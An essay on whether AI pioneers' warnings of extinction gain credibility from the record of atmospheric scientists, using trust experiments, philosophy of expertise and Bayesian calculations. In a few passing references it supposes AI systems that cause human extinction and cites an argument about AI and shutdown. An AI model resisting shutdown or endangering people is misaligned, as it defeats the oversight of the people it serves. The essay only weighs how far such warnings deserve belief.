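Scientists seem to lose more trust by supporting a party or candidate than by supporting a policy. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment in which only some participants learned of this. Trump supporters who learned of it became slightly less inclined to think that American scientists in general were well informed and unbiased, and they lost considerably more trust in Nature itself. Biden supporters' trust in scientists hardly changed, so it did not offset the loss among Trump supporters.

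Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found a similar loss of credibility for academics who lean left and those who lean right. They showed 3,700 Americans invented profiles of academics whose social media posts leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. Participants found the neutral academics the most credible, and the more strongly an academic's posts leaned either way, the less they believed the research.

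This makes the choice of platform a problem for AI witnesses. Hinton briefed senators in September 2026 at the invitation of Bernie Sanders, and voters who dislike Sanders may think less of Hinton as a result. Senators from both parties chaired hearings on ozone. Which senator invites a scientist has no bearing on whether the scientist is right, so the invitation would be a poor reason to doubt Hinton.

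### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether an unlikely speaker could be persuasive. Participants read either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor arguing for the law to become tougher or more lenient. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for leniency, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, and did about as well as the prosecutor, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*.

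The usual explanation is that listeners look for the reason behind what a speaker says. A criminal benefits from lenient courts, so when he asks for tougher ones, listeners infer that the facts convinced him.

Later researchers found the same pattern in environmental disputes. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken showed that a speaker on pollution was more persuasive when he took a position people would not have expected from his background or audience. Forty years later Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual line, corrected misinformation about climate change more effectively than Democrats or scientists.

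This is encouraging for a researcher who resigns, provided that the audience knows what he gave up. Coxon should be more convincing to someone who has heard about his lost Anthropic shares. Leaving a private company may also help. Beall and colleagues cite research by Christine Critchley, who found that people suspect privately funded scientists of seeking personal gain and therefore trust them less than university-funded ones. But a listener who thinks that Coxon wanted fame, or a new career as a critic of AI, can explain his warning without believing that there is any danger.

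The prediction for an executive depends on what the audience thinks is in his interest. People who assume that companies want to hide their products' faults will think Altman is speaking against his own interest, and should find his warning as persuasive as the criminal's plea for tougher courts. But those who have heard Ng's accusation that such warnings serve big companies may think Altman is promoting his own, even if they never check whether the accusation is true.

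Executives who keep building what they warn about also risk losing credibility because of their own conduct. Shahzeen Attari and her colleagues, in experiments described by van Sebille and colleagues, told participants about a climate scientist's own energy use. A large carbon footprint badly damaged the scientist's credibility and reduced support for the policies he recommended. The participants were probably being unfair about the science, because a scientist's flights have no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. An AI executive's conduct is more informative, because someone who believes his product could kill everyone has a strong reason to stop making it. He can reply that somebody less careful would build it anyway, but he then has to persuade the audience of that as well as the warning.

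All of this is extrapolation, since a criminal talking about courts is a long way from a chief executive talking about superintelligence.

### How Americans see AI scientists and climate scientists

To judge whether credibility carries over from atmospheric scientists to AI pioneers, it helps to know how much each group already has. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. The five measures were whether people see the scientists as credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct their errors, and beneficial to people like themselves and to the country.

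People rated AI scientists lowest overall. The difference came mainly from one part of the prudence measure, the belief that the scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology and choice of news media predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) conducted a separate national survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found that AI is not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

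The low score for prudence does not necessarily weaken Hinton and Bengio's warnings, because people who think AI research has unintended consequences already partly agree with them. They may even find a warning from an AI scientist especially convincing, as they would a criminal's argument for tougher courts. "AI scientists" is also a broad label, and the people who gave the low ratings may have been thinking of researchers who build chatbots rather than those who resign over concerns about them.

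Comparing AI pioneers to climate scientists may add less credibility than Hansen's admirers suppose. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew Research Center finding that only 32 percent of Americans thought the best available science influenced climate researchers' findings most of the time, and only 23 percent thought concern for the public's interests did. Conservatives in Kotcher's experiment found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he engaged in advocacy. Comparing Hinton to Hansen could therefore make conservatives believe Hinton less, and draw AI into a partisan dispute that has so far mostly not involved it. Rowland and Molina may be a safer comparison, since the ozone dispute is over and most people have probably forgotten who was on which side.

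In the waves that the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) describes, half the panel rated climate scientists in November 2023 and the other half rated AI scientists in February 2024. Nobody rated both, so the survey does not show how people judge the two groups when they consider them together.

### Warnings about extinction

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

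This answers the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems, at least in the short time between reading a headline and filling in a questionnaire. But Hoes and Gilardi compared topics, so their result cannot show whether the same warning would carry more weight from Hinton than from Altman. To find out, researchers would have to keep the wording fixed and change only the speaker's name and job.

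### A test of the comparison itself

Researchers could test the comparison with atmospheric scientists in much the same way, by showing every participant the same short warning from an AI researcher and randomly varying what accompanies it.

| Group | What participants read alongside the warning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral sentence about the researcher's career |
| 2 | That two chemists warned about CFCs in 1974 and were largely right |
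| 3 | That Hansen warned Congress about global warming in 1988 and was largely right |
| 4 | That government scientists warned of a swine flu epidemic in 1976 and it never came |

Everyone would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI and rate their trust in the researcher, which they could do on a slider from 0 to 100 like the one in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much credibility carries over from the ozone story. Comparing the second and third groups, separately for Republicans and Democrats, would show whether the two parties respond differently to Hansen's name.

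The swine flu group matters because some scientific warnings have failed. If the two successes raise participants' belief but the failure doesn't lower it, participants are not treating the record as evidence.

The test would need a lot of people, because one added sentence is unlikely to change many minds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

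n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 565 people in each group, and detecting 3 points takes about 1,570.

A further refinement would bear more directly on whom people should believe. Half of the second group could also learn that the chemists relied on reaction rates measured in a laboratory, and that AI researchers have no equivalent law. Participants who treated the ozone story as evidence ought then to give it less weight. If this half trusted the AI researcher as much as the other half did, the comparison would be influencing them by association rather than as evidence.

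## When one group's record supports another's word

A senator who cannot check the chemistry of ozone or the theory of neural networks still has to decide whom to believe. Philosophers have suggested several methods for doing this, mostly for cases where two experts disagree. The comparison of Hinton to Rowland is a stranger case because Hinton's supporters cite Rowland's success as a reason to believe Hinton.

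### Whose record counts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Most of these give a novice little help in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, because the two men shared a prize, their colleagues are divided, and each has had some stake in the dispute. A novice can't judge most of their premises, but can notice if one of them keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. Goldman counts that as a modest sign of expertise, though a polished debater can fake it.

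He thinks track records may be the best evidence. People without expertise can use them because some of an expert's answers become easy to check with time. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Rowland and Hansen passed a test of this kind. Once instruments had recorded less ozone and more warmth, people who knew no chemistry or physics could tell that the two men had known something about the atmosphere.

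Goldman also explains that trust in a proven expert can extend to people the expert has trained or vouches for. Neither connection exists between Rowland and Hinton. Rowland trained atmospheric chemists, and Susan Solomon disclaimed any expertise in AI. Hinton does have a record of his own, since he persisted with neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues doubted them. That is a good reason to trust his judgement of what such networks can learn, but a much weaker reason to trust his judgement of what they will do to humanity, and his forecast about radiologists was wrong.

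### Builders as forecasters

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls experts who judge matters outside their competence "epistemic trespassers". One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

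It is easy to miss when experts trespass outside their field if a question belongs to several fields at once, as the question of whether AI will kill everyone does. How capable the systems will become is a question for computer scientists, but whether a machine could make a fatal germ is partly a question for biologists. Security specialists know more about keeping out intruders, and political scientists know more about what governments would do. Hinton and Bengio, who built neural networks, are therefore experts on part of the question and novices on much of the rest.

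Rowland's warning also went beyond his own field. He had studied the chemistry of radioactive atoms, but the case against CFCs also required knowledge of how air mixes, how ultraviolet light causes skin cancer and what a ban would cost. The most serious effect he failed to predict, the Antarctic ozone hole, depended partly on polar winds and clouds, which meteorologists studied.

Rowland could nevertheless argue, with good reason, that his skills carried over. Ballantyne describes an experiment, first run in 1908, in which boys shot at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters changed the target's depth. They knew a principle that held at both depths, much as Rowland knew that chlorine would react with ozone in the stratosphere as it does in a flask. Psychologists find that skills transfer much less reliably when the new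 task is very different from the old one. Predicting how a society responds is very different from understanding how a network learns, so Hinton would need a record of good forecasts about society to show that his skills had carried over.

Hinton could reply that nobody is an expert on superintelligent machines, so he isn't trespassing on anyone's field. That is fair for the question as a whole, but biologists and security specialists do study parts of it. The objection that he is trespassing applies equally to LeCun, who isn't a biologist either. It is a reason to put less weight on what either man says about extinction, and it doesn't favour a low estimate of the danger over a high one.

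Ballantyne suggests that experts who must cross into other fields should work with colleagues from those fields. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think such "trespassers" have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but add that a trespasser must also know whom to defer to. Bengio's International AI Safety Report, with about 100 contributors, meets this requirement better than interviews with individual AI pioneers do.

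Experts who admit the limits of their knowledge may still overstep them. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that a court witness who strays outside his field is trespassing even if he says he isn't speaking as an expert. By that standard, Hinton trespassed when he advised Canadian senators on policy, despite his disclaimer about it.

### What a careful listener should have concluded in 1974

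In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more optimistic than Goldman about laypeople's ability to assess scientists. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whether scientists are expert, honest and responsive to criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. Until they agree, she writes, "the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment."

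Rowland would not have scored especially well on expertise, which Anderson ranks on eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field. In 1974 Rowland was probably at the fourth level, for scientists from outside a field who have some related skill. He did much better on responsiveness. He and Molina published in a scientific journal before they went to the newspapers, and two years later they announced a finding that weakened their own case.

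Bengio also does fairly well on this test because he has published long replies to the objections he hears. Coxon went straight to the public, which Anderson counts against a scientist. But Coxon was mostly reporting what he had seen at work, and there is no journal that publishes such reports.

Under Anderson's rule about agreement, a layperson should have suspended judgement about CFCs in 1974 and about Hansen's claim in 1988, and should do so now about extinction from AI. The ozone story makes no difference, since the rule depends only on how far present experts agree. The rule also shows how little can be learned from agreement at an early stage. A layperson who followed it would have withheld belief from two warnings that turned out to be largely right, just as they would have from warnings that turned out to be wrong.

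People can act while suspending judgement. Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans more than a year before the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

### Remembering the warnings that came true

If the ozone layer had turned out to be safe, Rowland would be a minor figure in the history of chemistry, and people would not compare Hinton to him.

This kind of selection can make scientists' alarms look far more reliable than they are. Suppose scientists issue 100 alarms and 20 come true. If people remember 90 percent of the correct alarms and 10 percent of the mistaken ones, they will remember 18 correct alarms and 8 mistaken ones. Alarms will seem to come true 69 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

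Selection can also make a warning look like a false alarm, because the disaster may not happen if governments act on the warning. Rowland's forecast that a tenth of the ozone layer would disappear is hard to judge for this reason.

People who make the comparison also select among the AI pioneers, choosing Hinton and Bengio and leaving out LeCun. If they had wanted a parallel to scientists who rightly resisted a popular alarm, they could just as easily have chosen LeCun.

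### Carl Sagan and the smoke from Kuwait

One failed warning also concerned the atmosphere. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began to burn Kuwait's oil wells. The astronomer Carl Sagan said on Nightline that the smoke could have effects like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused the "year without a summer". Discover (1992) reported that he thought massive crop failures seemed "in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

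He reasoned that soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot with it. If the smoke rose high enough, it would stay up for a long time and spread. If it cooled the Tibetan plateau even slightly, it might shut off the monsoon that hundreds of millions of people depended on for food.

Sagan was more careful in print. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), he conceded he could not be certain, but thought the danger likely enough to affect both sides' war plans. He also said the fires would not damage the ozone layer or measurably strengthen the greenhouse effect. King Hussein of Jordan had feared they would speed up global warming, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992).

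Iraqi troops then set fire to hundreds of wells, which tested the forecast. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and the monsoon came. The soot was about half as dark as expected, so it was less able to lift itself. It also mixed with water, so rain probably washed it out faster. Firefighters put out the last fire in November, although some early estimates had allowed three years.

Sagan had worked out the forecast with Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen, and Crutzen later shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Rowland and Molina for research on ozone. Crutzen got this forecast wrong, so success with one atmospheric problem does not guarantee success with another. Rowland's record would have to carry over even further, to a different person in a different science. Turco had extrapolated his figures for smoke from small experimental fires, but the soot from a burning oil field behaved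 differently.

Other scientists did better. Richard Small, at a California think tank, had predicted that most of the smoke would rise about two miles, and British and German teams had expected local cooling and a normal monsoon. According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, some people expected cooling, ranging from a slight local chill to a global catastrophe, while others expected greenhouse gases from the fires to cause warming. When predictions cover almost every possible outcome, someone is bound to be nearly right, so being nearly right is only weak evidence of skill.

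S. Fred Singer, the physicist who opposed Sagan on Nightline, shows how badly a record can mislead. He later wrote for the Independent Institute that the smoke had rained out after a few days and that the theory behind Sagan's fears was "politics disguised as science." He had been on the winning side of the argument about the fires. But he was also one of the best-known scientists to reject the consensus on global warming, so a viewer who decided in 1991 to trust him on the atmosphere would have been badly misinformed about the climate.

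Discover raised the possibility that people would draw a similar conclusion about climate scientists in general and stop listening to them about warming because of the fires. The magazine responded by citing ozone loss. It conceded that early simulations had been wildly inaccurate, but said the principle had proved correct. That was a reasonable use of the precedent, because the climate modellers of 1992 also relied on well-tested physics, unlike today's AI researchers.

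### Which past cases to count

The obvious way to correct for selective memory is to count all the warnings of a certain kind and see how many came true, but it is hard to decide which kind to count.

| Class of warning | Largely came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric scientists on large-scale harm | CFCs and ozone, global warming | Smoke from Kuwait |
| Scientists on the products of their own field | A nuclear arms race, predicted by physicists in 1945 | Disasters from gene splicing, feared by biologists in 1974 |
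| Scientists on mass death within a few years | None of the cases discussed here | The famines of the 1970s that Paul Ehrlich predicted, the swine flu epidemic of 1976 |
| Anyone on human extinction | None | All those whose dates have passed |

Each row suggests a different rate, but none has enough cases to be reliable. The cases are also hard to score. The biologists of 1974 asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and the work later went ahead under safety rules. No known disaster followed, perhaps partly because of those rules. Ehrlich, a biologist who studied butterflies, was outside his field when he predicted how much food farmers could grow, so his failure may belong in a list of trespassers instead.

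The last row is also misleading because nobody would be left to record a warning of extinction that came true. The list of successes would be empty even if some of the warnings had been well founded.

People cannot agree on a reference class because they disagree about the warning. Those who think Bengio's argument about shutdown is sound theory will group it with the argument about CFCs, while those who think it is speculation will group it with failed prophecies. Either choice assumes most of what a count of past warnings is meant to establish.

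Researchers could reduce the problem by setting the rules before they look at the results. They might take every scientist who warned a congressional committee between 1970 and 2000 of a large future harm, and ask people who don't know how the comparison with AI would come out to score the predictions. This sample would at least include the forgotten witnesses.

### When a likeness supports an inference

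In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse offered an alternative to counting cases. She asked what two things must have in common before a fact about one becomes evidence about the other. A classic example is sound and light, where echoes resemble reflections and pitch resembles colour. For such resemblances to support an inference, Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that the two things not differ in any way essential to that connection.

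People want to infer that the AI warning is right, so it helps to ask what made Rowland's warning right and whether the AI researchers have that too.

| Feature of Rowland and Molina's warning | Shared by the AI warning? | Did it help to make the warning right? |
|---|---|---|
| They spoke before the main harm appeared | Yes | No |
| Industry and other critics attacked them | Yes | No |
| They went beyond the field they had trained in | Yes | No |
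| They relied on reactions measured in a laboratory | No | Yes |
| Other groups repeated their calculations | Hardly | Yes, by exposing errors |

The ozone and AI warnings differ in the features that mattered most to Rowland's success, and most of what they share had nothing to do with it. So on Hesse's conditions, the ozone story gives very little support to the claim that AI endangers humanity.

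The atmospheric scientists' record gives a little more support to a modest claim about people, that those who admit mistakes are more likely to be right. Rowland was willing to correct himself in public, which presumably helped him get things right. Hinton and Bengio have also admitted mistakes, and a listener may reasonably trust them more for it. But that trust rests on their own conduct and would be just as reasonable without the CFC case.

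### Adding up the witnesses

A calculation can show how much room this leaves for the precedent. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears an eminent researcher warn of it. She thinks that such a researcher would give this warning 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The rule for updating is:

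new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

The effect of a second warning depends on how the second researcher came to believe it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Once a listener has heard the guru, hearing a follower should change nothing, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. The ratio that matters for the second witness is therefore:

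chance of the second warning, given the first and a real danger ÷ chance of the second warning, given the first and no danger

A slavish follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both chances are 100 percent and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for somebody who repeats the guru's opinions 80 percent of the time regardless of their truth. It rises above 1 only if the second witness would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake.

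Bengio is certainly no slavish follower of Hinton, but they share many of their reasons. The senator might give him a ratio of 1.2.

| What the senator has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5 percent |
| One witness, ratio 3 | 3 to 19 | 14 percent |
| A second, fully independent witness, ratio 3 | 9 to 19 | 32 percent |
| Instead, a second witness who mostly repeats the first, ratio 1.2 | 3.6 to 19 | 16 percent |
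| The first witness, the one who mostly repeats him, and an eminent researcher who disagrees, ratio 0.5 | 1.8 to 19 | 9 percent |

The last row uses the original assumption that such researchers warn 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent when it isn't. They therefore fail to warn 40 percent of the time when it is real and 80 percent when it isn't, so one who isn't worried halves the odds of danger. In this example, a senator who counts Hinton and Bengio but leaves out LeCun makes a larger error than one who ignores ozone.

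Some philosophers think Goldman gives too little weight to the agreement of followers. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about witnesses who aren't independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail, for example, when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a careful young researcher with many possible teachers decides that Hinton is right, her choice is some evidence about Hinton, even if she adds no argument of her own.

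The ozone precedent can enter this calculation only by changing the ratios. Rowland's success has no bearing on what AI systems will do, but it may affect how far the senator trusts scientists who give early warnings. (It might also remind her that new products sometimes damage the planet. But she presumably knew that when she settled on 5 percent, and shouldn't count it again.)

Suppose a witness is either discerning or an alarmist. A discerning witness warns 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent if it isn't, while an alarmist warns 60 percent of the time in either case. If the senator is 80 percent sure that a witness is discerning, she expects a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent if it isn't, a ratio of 3. If she reads about Rowland and becomes 85 percent sure, the ratio rises to about 3.4, and her probability of danger after one warning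 goes from 14 to 15 percent. If she then reads about Sagan and her trust drops to 75 percent, the ratio falls to about 2.7 and the probability to 12 percent. Even if the ozone story convinced her completely that the witness was discerning, the ratio would be 6 and the probability 24 percent.

Other numbers would give other results, but the precedent has a limited effect in any version of this calculation. It can make the senator more confident that a witness is good at telling real dangers from false ones, but it can't improve the witness's judgment or make two witnesses who share their reasons independent of each other.

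### Taking away a reason for dismissal

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and concede that the ozone story is no reason to believe Hinton. On this defence, the story still shows that scientists who predict a global disaster before anyone has seen any damage are not always wrong, which removes a bad reason for ignoring him.

In an example from Goldman, a man sits in his parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions, but he loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Suppose instead that a third person had mistakenly told him the speaker was blindfolded. Learning of the mistake would restore his original reason to believe the speaker, even though he would have learned nothing new about the cars.

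The ozone story works the same way for a listener who thinks all early warnings are worthless. That listener gives every witness a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 5 percent. Rowland is a counterexample, and if the listener then gives the witness a ratio of 3, the probability rises to 14 percent. So the defence is slightly too modest, because removing a bad reason for disbelief can change what a person believes. The support still comes from whatever makes the witness worth hearing rather than from the CFC case itself.

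Rowland's success refutes the claim that scientists' warnings of catastrophe are always wrong, but few critics make that claim, and one success doesn't refute the weaker claim that such warnings are usually wrong. Sceptics such as Vermeer and Khlaaf say that nobody can test the argument about extinction. Rowland's case doesn't answer them, because his argument could be tested. Sagan's failure shows that a warning can be wrong even when it comes from an eminent scientist with a computer model. A listener who takes both cases seriously still has to examine the evidence for the warning.

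### Acting on a small probability

Sagan answered people who doubted his forecast by appealing, in the Los Angeles Times, to the military principle that planners must consider even remote possibilities if the consequences are serious enough. People who worry about AI make the same appeal. If it works, legislators can act on Hinton's warning without believing it.

The principle is sound if the precaution is cheap enough. A precaution with cost C that removes a fraction r of a possible loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than:

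C ÷ (r × L)

If a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve a loss of 100 units, it is worth taking at any probability of that loss above 2 percent. The imaginary senator should support it before she hears any witnesses. If the precaution costs 10 units, the probability must be above 20 percent. She should reject it at that price if the second witness mostly repeats the first, and accept it if the two are independent and nobody of equal standing disagrees. Reading about Rowland, which raised her estimate from 14 to 15 percent, changes neither decision.

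The appeal to high stakes makes the comparison with Rowland less important, because if the stakes alone justify a policy, nobody needs to establish how far to trust the witnesses.

The Iraqis would have lost little by following Sagan's own advice to reconsider burning the wells, which would have been a good idea even if his forecast was entirely wrong. The American response to swine flu in 1976 is a more worrying example. Officials feared a repeat of the deadly influenza of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the government halted the programme that December after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. The decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable given what officials knew, but it shows that a precaution against a terrible but unlikely event can itself do harm.

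The AI witnesses' requests vary in the same way. The chatbot tests that Hinton wants cost little, and a legislator could require them even while thinking he is probably wrong about extinction. Coxon's temporary ban would cost a great deal if the danger is not real, so a legislator has much more reason to examine the evidence behind his warning.
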